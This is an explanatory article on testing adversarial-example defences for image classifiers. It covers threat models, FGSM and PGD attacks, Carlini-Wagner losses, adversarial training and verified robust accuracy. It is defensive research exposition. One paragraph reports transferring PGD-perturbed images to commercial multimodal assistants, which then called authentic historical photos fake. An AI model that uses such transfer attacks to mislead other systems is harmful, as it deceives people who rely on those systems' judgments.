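# Adaptive white-box attacks: testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works

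## What does it mean to test a defence against an attacker who knows it?

Adaptive white-box attacks test whether a machine-learning model withstands deliberate tampering with its input. The tester plays an attacker who knows the model's full design, including any defence added to it, and builds an attack to fit that design. The method developed through work on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but most were broken soon after publication. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing defences properly.

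### From a panda to a gibbon

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image is represented as a row of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class. These scores are called logits and written z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, where the probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j. The label is the class with the highest score.

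Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The training algorithm follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For each pixel value, this gradient shows how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

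Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the field its standard picture. They took a photograph of a panda and a network called GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs whose usual benchmark has a thousand classes. They computed the gradient with respect to the input, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss:

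x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The original and altered pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprinted figure in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, as it commonly is, the loss rose from about 0.55 to at least 4.96.

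The altered copy is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents projected gradient descent (PGD) as a more powerful, many-step version of this attack. PGD takes repeated small steps and returns to the allowed region after each one.

### How large a change counts as small

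We measure how slight a change is with a norm of δ, the difference between the altered input and the original. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may give δ.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. A common ℓ∞ budget for these images is 8/255, or about 0.031. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once.

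If every value moves by the full eight levels, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Within that ℓ2 budget, however, the attacker could move two colour values all the way from 0 to 1, because the norm of that change is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The ℓ∞ budget rules this out because it limits the change in each value to 8/255. A model that resists attacks within one budget may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks within the other.

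Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why a change of eight levels per input can be enough to change a label. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. With n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, each input contributes only about 0.0003, but the total shift is nearly 1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out; if all the weights had size 0.01, the typical shift would be under 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

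A reasonable budget depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.25, a quarter of the full range. The pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

Norm bounds only crudely represent what real attackers can do. Someone disguising malware does not care how many bytes change, provided the program still runs and does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend them because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

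### The rest of the threat model

The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, is allowed to change and is trying to achieve. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claims.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, so a defender makes a stronger claim by saying a defence resists untargeted ones. On ImageNet, however, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) preferred targeted attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, because some of the thousand classes are very similar and labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman is only a minor error.

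Athalye and colleagues also list what a defender might disclose or hide:

- the model's architecture and weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- the randomness that a defence uses at test time, meaning either the actual random values or only the distribution they come from
- where the weights stay secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether a query returns logits or only the top label

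In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the defence, and can compute gradients through all of it. In Athalye and colleagues' version, the attacker knows how the defence draws random values at test time, but not the values themselves. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no gradients of the target and works from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. An attacker who uses the outputs can try many changes to estimate which ones help. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025). An attacker who uses a substitute makes adversarial examples against a model that is open to inspection and hopes that they also fool the target. NIST calls the many intermediate cases, such as a known architecture with unknown weights, "gray-box".

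A test should not restrict the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues count two defences as equally robust if one takes a second per image to break and the other takes ten. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, accept that real security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, but a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not have that kind of security.

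### What defenders have tried

Most published defences belong to one of a few families, and many combine several:

- Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns.
- Input cleaning runs each input through a filter or a generative model to strip out the perturbation before classification.
- Randomisation alters the input or the network by chance at every use, for instance by resizing and padding the image at random, so that the attacker cannot prepare for one exact computation.
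- Detection looks for statistical signs of tampering and rejects suspicious inputs.
- Ensembles pool several models in the hope that no single perturbation fools them all.
- Certified methods prove that no change within the budget can alter the label of a given input.

According to NIST, three classes of defence have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. The last two are certified approaches, and randomised smoothing works by taking the most likely label under random noise. All three reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs or require more computation.

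### Attacks that fit the defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. The timing matters because defenders tend to patch their defences. After a patch, an attack built for the old version no longer counts as adaptive, and someone has to build a new one. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on unseen test data.

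Suppose a defence blurs every image before classifying it. An attacker who ignores the blur computes gradients on the bare classifier and adds the resulting perturbation to the image. The blur smears the perturbation, the classifier gives the right label, and the defender reports a success. An adaptive attacker treats the blur and the classifier as one function, takes gradients through both, and looks for a perturbation that still works after blurring. Athalye and colleagues note that this is often enough to defeat the defence when the operation is smooth, as blurring is. The first attack did not search for the defended model's weak points, so its failure is not evidence about them.

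Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against this weaker attacker. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing the paper to support the practice. Running a strong published attack at its default settings is not an adequate test either, because its designers tuned it against earlier defences.

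Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Many of the original authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. A paper's claim to have tested adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness until a reader has checked what the attacks were.

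### Why assume that the attacker knows the design?

The assumption that the attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Designs leak and staff change jobs, and a system that depends on a secret design has no good way to recover once somebody learns it.

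Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defence to keep a secret, but Carlini and colleagues ask that the defender be able to replace it easily after a leak and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each classification qualifies, provided its distribution is public. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

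The objection to white-box testing is that real attackers rarely have anything like white-box access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see a network intrusion detector's gradients nor readily query it, and cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), recommends that testers put simple techniques first. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

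This is good evidence of what attackers do now, but weaker evidence of what they would do against a better defence, since someone who can get past a detector by cropping a logo has no reason to compute a gradient. A defender who expects to keep the weights secret can rely on that, as long as the threat model includes the secrecy as a condition of the claim. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose model outsiders cannot access needs a very different evaluation from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. But Athalye and colleagues say that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. A model that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to attackers who know less, but the reverse does not follow.

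Keeping a model secret can also protect it less than its owners expect. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD, a technique from 2016, against public image-recognition models, mostly within the same budget of 8/255. They then gave the altered images to commercial systems whose weights and architecture they did not know. In one experiment they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked each system five times whether each one was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. The sample was small, and the team picked the images by hand.

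### One success against any number of failures

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working method to show that a defence fails, whereas the defender has to show that no method can work.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the defenders claimed. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a well-stated claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. One fooled image does not refute this claim, which allows for errors on one image in ten, but an attack that reduces test-set accuracy to 60% within the 0.031 limit does, however many other attacks failed. An attack that exceeds the limit or uses a different norm may show that the defence is of little practical use, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, because the defenders never claimed to resist it.

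A failed attack does not prove that a defence works, because the attack may have missed inputs that fool the model. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy. If an attacker can change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight levels in either direction, each value has up to 17 settings, and a single image has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, which is too many to check. Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Attacks search far more effectively than random sampling, but they can still miss failures, sometimes because the defence has merely made the gradients useless.

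Certified methods only partly solve this problem. A certificate rules out every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet, but only for the inputs the defender checked, not for new images.

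## How does projected gradient descent find an adversarial example?

An attack on a classifier is a search for the worst input within the budget. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and θ for the network's weights. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label stays constant across whole regions of inputs and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to move in. The attacker therefore tries to increase the loss instead, because it changes smoothly with the input.

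### One step

Close to x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently between −ε and ε. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ equals ε · sign(gᵢ), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that made the classifier label the panda a gibbon. It changes even the least important pixels by the full ε, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel, not on how many pixels change.

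For a linear model, the approximation is exact, so the attack is exact too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images after an FGSM step of 0.25.

In a deep network, the gradient at x describes how the loss changes only near x, so a single large step can end at a point where that gradient is no longer accurate. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an ImageNet result in which the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 colour levels. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and many more, but FGSM's single step gained little from the increase.

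### Many short steps

One remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this as the "basic iterative method". Each step moved every pixel by one colour level. For a budget of ε levels, the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so a budget of eight levels gave ten steps. PGD is almost the same algorithm. Carlini and colleagues say the only real difference is PGD's random starting point, and they advise against treating the two attacks as independent tests.

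Under an ℓ∞ budget, one round of PGD goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point xᵗ.
2. Move to xᵗ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
3. Clip each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and then to the range from 0 to 1.

The third step, projection, replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For example, a pixel that starts at 0.98 with a budget of 0.031 can end up anywhere from 0.949 to 1.

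An ℓ2 budget needs a different step and a different projection. The best direction for a step of fixed ℓ2 length is the gradient itself, so the step is α · g/‖g‖₂, and pixels with larger gradients change more. If the total change δ is then longer than ε, the attacker multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to ε without changing its direction. Finally, the attacker clips the image to valid pixel values. This cannot lengthen δ, because the original pixel values already lie between 0 and 1.

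Both versions discard the gradient's length and keep only information about its direction. This is useful because the length can change greatly during an attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used an objective based on the usual training loss and measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, roughly a millionth, around the original image, and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. Steps proportional to the raw gradient would therefore be tiny at first and much larger later.

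### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image with only two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40), and a linear model. The margin m is the score of the true class minus the score of its rival, and the label is correct as long as m is positive:

m = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5

At the start, m is 1.00 − 1.20 + 0.50 = 0.30. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, takes steps of 0.04, and uses −m as the loss. The gradient of −m is (−2, 3), so every step lowers the first pixel by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04.

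| Step | Point before clipping | Point after clipping | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44) | (0.46, 0.44) | 0.10 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.48) | (0.42, 0.48) | −0.10 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.52) | (0.40, 0.50) | −0.20 |

The label changes at the second step. The third step overshoots the budget by 0.02 in each pixel, and clipping brings the point back to the corner (0.40, 0.50). Any further step would end at the same corner. No permitted change lowers the score further, because the largest possible drop is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.50, which takes the score from 0.30 to −0.20. A single FGSM step of 0.1 would also have reached this corner.

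An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 gives the attacker less room, since the permitted region is now a disc inside the old square. The gradient has length √13, or about 3.61, so a step of length 0.04 lowers the margin by 0.144. Two steps take the margin from 0.30 to 0.156 and then to 0.012. The third step increases the length of δ to 0.12, rescaling reduces it to 0.10, and the margin ends at −0.061.

### Where the exactness goes

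The example works out perfectly because the gradient is the same at every point, but in a deep network the gradient varies. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that networks built from the popular ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, are piecewise linear. Within one piece the gradient is constant and the reasoning above holds. At the border with the next piece the gradient can change abruptly, and a region of 3,072 dimensions may contain a huge number of pieces. PGD follows the local slope, so it can settle at a local maximum, where no small move increases the loss even though some distant permitted point has a much higher loss.

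Projected gradient descent can miss an adversarial example because of where it starts. Suppose the attacker may change a single pixel by any d from −0.1 to 0.1, and the margin is 0.15 at d = 0. To the right, the margin falls to 0.05 at d = 0.05 and then rises again. To the left, it rises to 0.20 at d = −0.03 and then falls steadily to −0.10 at d = −0.1. An attack that starts from the original image moves right, stays near d = 0.05 and fails, even though there is an adversarial example at d = −0.1. An attack that starts below d = −0.03 moves left and finds it.

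This is why PGD usually begins at a random point in the permitted region and why careful testers run it several times. Here 35% of random starts succeed, so the chance that ten independent starts all fail is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts had proved effective in earlier work. An image counts as broken if any run breaks it, so the tester keeps the worst result for the defence on each image rather than averaging over the runs.

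Some losses require a random start. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which tests models that take both images and text, uses a PGD attack whose loss is the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the altered and original images. This distance is at its minimum at the original image, so the gradient there is zero and the sign step would not change the image.

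### Choosing the steps

The steps must add up to more than the budget, because the sign of the gradient can flip along the way and a random start may lie on the wrong side. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used three random starts and 20 steps of ε/4, which add up to five times the budget. *DRIFT* (2025) used 40 steps of ε/10.

If PGD takes too few steps and they are too small, it can be weaker than FGSM, the one-step method it is supposed to improve on. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, compared five step sizes for a ten-step PGD attack. With the conventional step of 0.01, PGD did less damage than FGSM, and it caught up only at steps of 0.05 and above. If the budget is 0.1, ten steps of 0.01 can move an input value from its original position to the edge of the allowed range only if its gradient has the same sign at every step.

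A sign step of 2ε always lands on a corner of the permitted box after clipping, so an attack with steps this long never tests points in the interior. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, but no fixed size was best for every model. They then designed a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

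To check that an attack runs for enough steps, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number and confirming that the attack does not succeed more often. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, they found that white-box attacks with a step size of one colour level generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million.

Running PGD from more random starts can find adversarial examples that adding steps to a single run misses. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tests both changes on an MNIST network trained to resist PGD with a budget of 0.3. From one start, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100. With twenty starts, it was 90.4% after 40 steps each and 89.3% after 100. The contrast was sharper for a CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Lengthening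 the attack to 100 steps from a single start lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 random starts lowered it to 52.9%, though on a subset of 1,000 images, so a little of that gap may be sampling error. If accuracy stops falling as steps are added, that is evidence that one run has converged, but another start could still reach a better maximum.

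### Looking for the smallest change instead

PGD fixes the budget and asks whether any change within it succeeds. The attack that Carlini and Wagner devised works the other way round, looking for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. Their ℓ2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max( (largest logit other than zₜ) − zₜ , −κ )

When κ is 0, its usual value, f is positive until class t has the highest logit and zero after that. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, which produces adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

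The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to staying close to the original image. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner use 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest c that works, and run 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser in each round. To avoid clipping, they write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over w. Afterwards they round every pixel to a whole colour level. Their changes are so small that rounding can undo an attack, and when it does, they restore the attack by adjusting one pixel at a time.

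They built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network on the smoothed output probabilities of another. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

Searching for the smallest change that causes a misclassification takes more computation than one PGD run, but it gives a distance for each image, so a tester can work out the accuracy at every budget from one set of results. Athalye and colleagues used PGD for ℓ∞ budgets and the Carlini–Wagner method for ℓ2, with between 100 and 10,000 steps. They thought the choice of optimiser mattered far less than using an iterative method.

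### Two losses

The part of this attack that other researchers have borrowed most freely is its loss, which works just as well inside PGD. For an untargeted attack it is easiest to see beside the usual training loss, the cross-entropy:

- cross-entropy: −z_y + log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K) ), where K is the number of classes
- margin loss: −z_y + (the largest logit other than z_y)

The margin loss is −m from the two-pixel example, and it is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, so an attacker who maximises it may prefer a correctly labelled image to a mislabelled one. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.40 and nine other classes share the rest equally, the label is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If the correct class has probability 0.48 and a single rival has 0.52, the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.73.

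Cross-entropy also flattens out when the network is very confident. If the logits are 5, 3 and 0 and the first class is correct, its probability is 0.88 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every predicted label unchanged, but the second class's probability falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. The gradient of the margin loss, by contrast, becomes 100 times larger, which doesn't change the PGD step because the step uses only the gradient's sign.

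The choice of loss affects the strength of the attack. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives within their own attack. With randomly chosen target classes, cross-entropy produced changes with an average ℓ2 norm of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin. They traced the problem to the constant c. The gradient of cross-entropy grows so much during the search that a c large enough to start it is far too large by the end. PGD has no such constant, but Croce and Hein still found a difference when they ran it with momentum and steps of ε/4. Average robust accuracy over their models was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. The margin loss is not always stronger, and its failure cases led them to propose a rescaled version called the DLR loss.

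### Training against the attack

PGD is also the core of adversarial training, the best-known defence. Aleksander Mądry and four colleagues at MIT set out the idea in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a min–max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over the data, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the start of this section. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network has to do well on the worst permitted version of each image. The attacker chooses δ after the defender has fixed θ, so the formula assumes a white-box attacker, as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains.

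Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training uses PGD as an approximation:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

Danskin's theorem justifies the third step. When the weights change slightly, the maximum loss changes at the same rate as the loss at the worst δ, so a defender who knows the worst δ can treat it as fixed and compute an ordinary gradient. The theorem requires a smoother function than a ReLU network, and it requires the exact maximum, which PGD isn't guaranteed to find. In practice, the training loss on adversarial examples still falls steadily. With seven PGD steps per image, each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

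A network's robustness depends heavily on the quality of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of ordinary images and FGSM examples, which reduced an MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry's group at MIT later found that, with larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to classify only the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and have no robustness to PGD. The size of the network also matters. The group's smallest networks, when trained against PGD, assigned every image to the same class.

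For CIFAR-10, they used a widened network and trained it on examples made by PGD with seven steps of two colour levels each, within a budget of eight levels. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and 46.8% under 30-step PGD with the margin loss.

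### What many random starts can show

All of this depends on PGD coming close to the true inner maximum. Mądry's group tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box would be, but for any one image and network their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The losses on the adversarially trained networks were much lower. From these results, the group conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack, meaning every attack that relies only on gradients of the loss.

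The experiment is good evidence that a single PGD run on such a network is typical of PGD runs. It is weaker evidence about the true maximum, because all 100,000 runs used the same search method. The group acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist and argued only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. The losses would also cluster on a network with useless gradients, because every run would stall at a similarly low loss. Similar losses can still fall on both sides of a decision boundary, which is how 20 restarts could lower the accuracy of the group's own MNIST network by a further 2.8 percentage points.

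Later work qualified the conjecture. Croce and Hein attacked the group's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum. At every fixed step size they tried, the loss levelled off at a lower value than it reached with their version of PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically and also uses only gradients.

Adversarial training held up much better than the conjecture. When Athalye and colleagues tested it in 2018, their attacks succeeded on some images but could not overturn the claims made for it. They measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, close to the 45.8% its inventors had reported. They added that the method had proved difficult to apply at ImageNet scale, and that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other norms. In 2020, Croce and Hein still listed it among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

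## What does a robust accuracy figure establish?

True robust accuracy is a worst case. An input counts as robust only if the classifier gives the right label at every permitted point around it. For n test inputs, the figure is

R = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ the minimum of c(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over all permitted δ ]

where c is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. One bad point anywhere in the permitted region turns an input's score from 1 to 0. The original image belongs to the region too, so images that the classifier already gets wrong count as failures.

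An attack tries only some of these points, so the accuracy left after any attack is at least R. Too few steps, a poor loss or a bug in the attack can only make the reported figure too high, provided the altered images stay within the budget and the tester checks their labels on the defended model.

A proof gives a lower bound on R. Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, shows that the model classifies 40 out of 100 images correctly under every permitted change. R is then at least 40%. If an attack breaks 45 of the other images, R is at most 55%. The gap between the two bounds comes from the remaining 15 images, which have been neither broken nor proved safe.

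### Combining attacks image by image

In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels all ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A finds adversarial examples for images 1 to 4, and attack B finds them for images 4 to 7. Robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone. But seven of the ten images have a known adversarial example, so robust accuracy under both attacks together is 30%.

Writing c(a(x)) for the score of image x after attack a, the two ways of combining the results are:

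- minimum of means: the minimum over attacks a of [ the mean over images x of c(a(x)) ] = min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6
- mean of minimums: the mean over images x of [ the minimum over attacks a of c(a(x)) ] = 3/10 = 0.3

A tester who runs several attacks can report the lowest accuracy under any single attack, or the share of images classified correctly under every attack (the mean of minimums). Both are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, R, and the mean of minimums is never the higher of the two. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean of minimums. It also matches the threat model, since an attacker can use whichever method works on each image. To compute it, a tester needs the result for each image as well as the total for each attack. If two attacks each break four images out of ten, the mean of minimums could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many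 images both attacks break.

The gain from combining attacks is usually smaller in practice, because strong attacks tend to succeed on the same images. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on each of their models. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four together, which was among the larger differences. On the network that Mądry's group had trained against PGD, it fell only from 44.28% to 44.04%.

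### How close PGD comes to the truth

For a small network, a solver can find R exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed the search for an adversarial example as linear inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

The difficult part is the ReLU unit, which computes w = max(v, 0) from its input v. Suppose v must lie between l and u for every permitted change to the image. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l is at least 0, it always outputs v. Tjeng and colleagues call a unit unstable if it could do either, and describe it with a switch s that is 0 or 1:

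w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u · s, w ≤ v − l · (1 − s)

The inequalities force w to be 0 when s = 0 and to equal v when s = 1, so they reproduce the network exactly. The solver then searches for a permitted image on which some wrong class has the highest score. Any such image is an adversarial example. If the solver shows that the inequalities have no solution, the original image is robust. Given enough time, it always reaches one of these two results.

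The table gives accuracies, converted from the errors that Tjeng and colleagues report. "Certified training" means training a network to lower a provable bound on its worst-case loss. The networks in the first four rows share an architecture, but each was trained for the budget shown in its row.

| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy after PGD | Accuracy after the solver's search | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
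| MNIST, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, PGD training, fully connected | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% |
| MNIST, PGD training, convolutional | 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| CIFAR-10, certified training, small | 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
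| CIFAR-10, certified training, ResNet | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

Where the last two columns agree, the true robust accuracy is known. The accuracy measured with PGD was too high by 0.27 points at a budget of 0.1 and by almost ten points at 0.4. These totals make PGD look more effective than it was, because they include images that the network got wrong without any attack. Of the images that the network originally labelled correctly but an attacker could make it mislabel, PGD succeeded on 89% at a budget of 0.1 but only 57% at 0.4.

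PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that when adversarial examples exist only near that edge, fewer of PGD's starting points lead to one. They add that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of networks for catching faulty verifiers, does something similar by planting adversarial examples, mostly very close to the decision boundary. In 22 of its 26 networks, strong attacks failed to find at least seven of them. Because these networks were built to contain adversarial examples that attacks miss, they show how badly an attack can mislead a tester, but not how often this happens.

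In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered ℓ2 budgets, which are harder to verify. They compared PGD with their own verifier, which was allowed 150 seconds per image. On a small MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, the network still classified 84.5% of the test images correctly under PGD, and the verifier proved 84.5% robust, so the true figure for those images is 84.5%. That network was designed to limit how fast its output could change with its input. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without that limit, with a budget of 32/255, the figures were 63.5% under PGD and 49% proved by the verifier, so the true figure could be anywhere between them.

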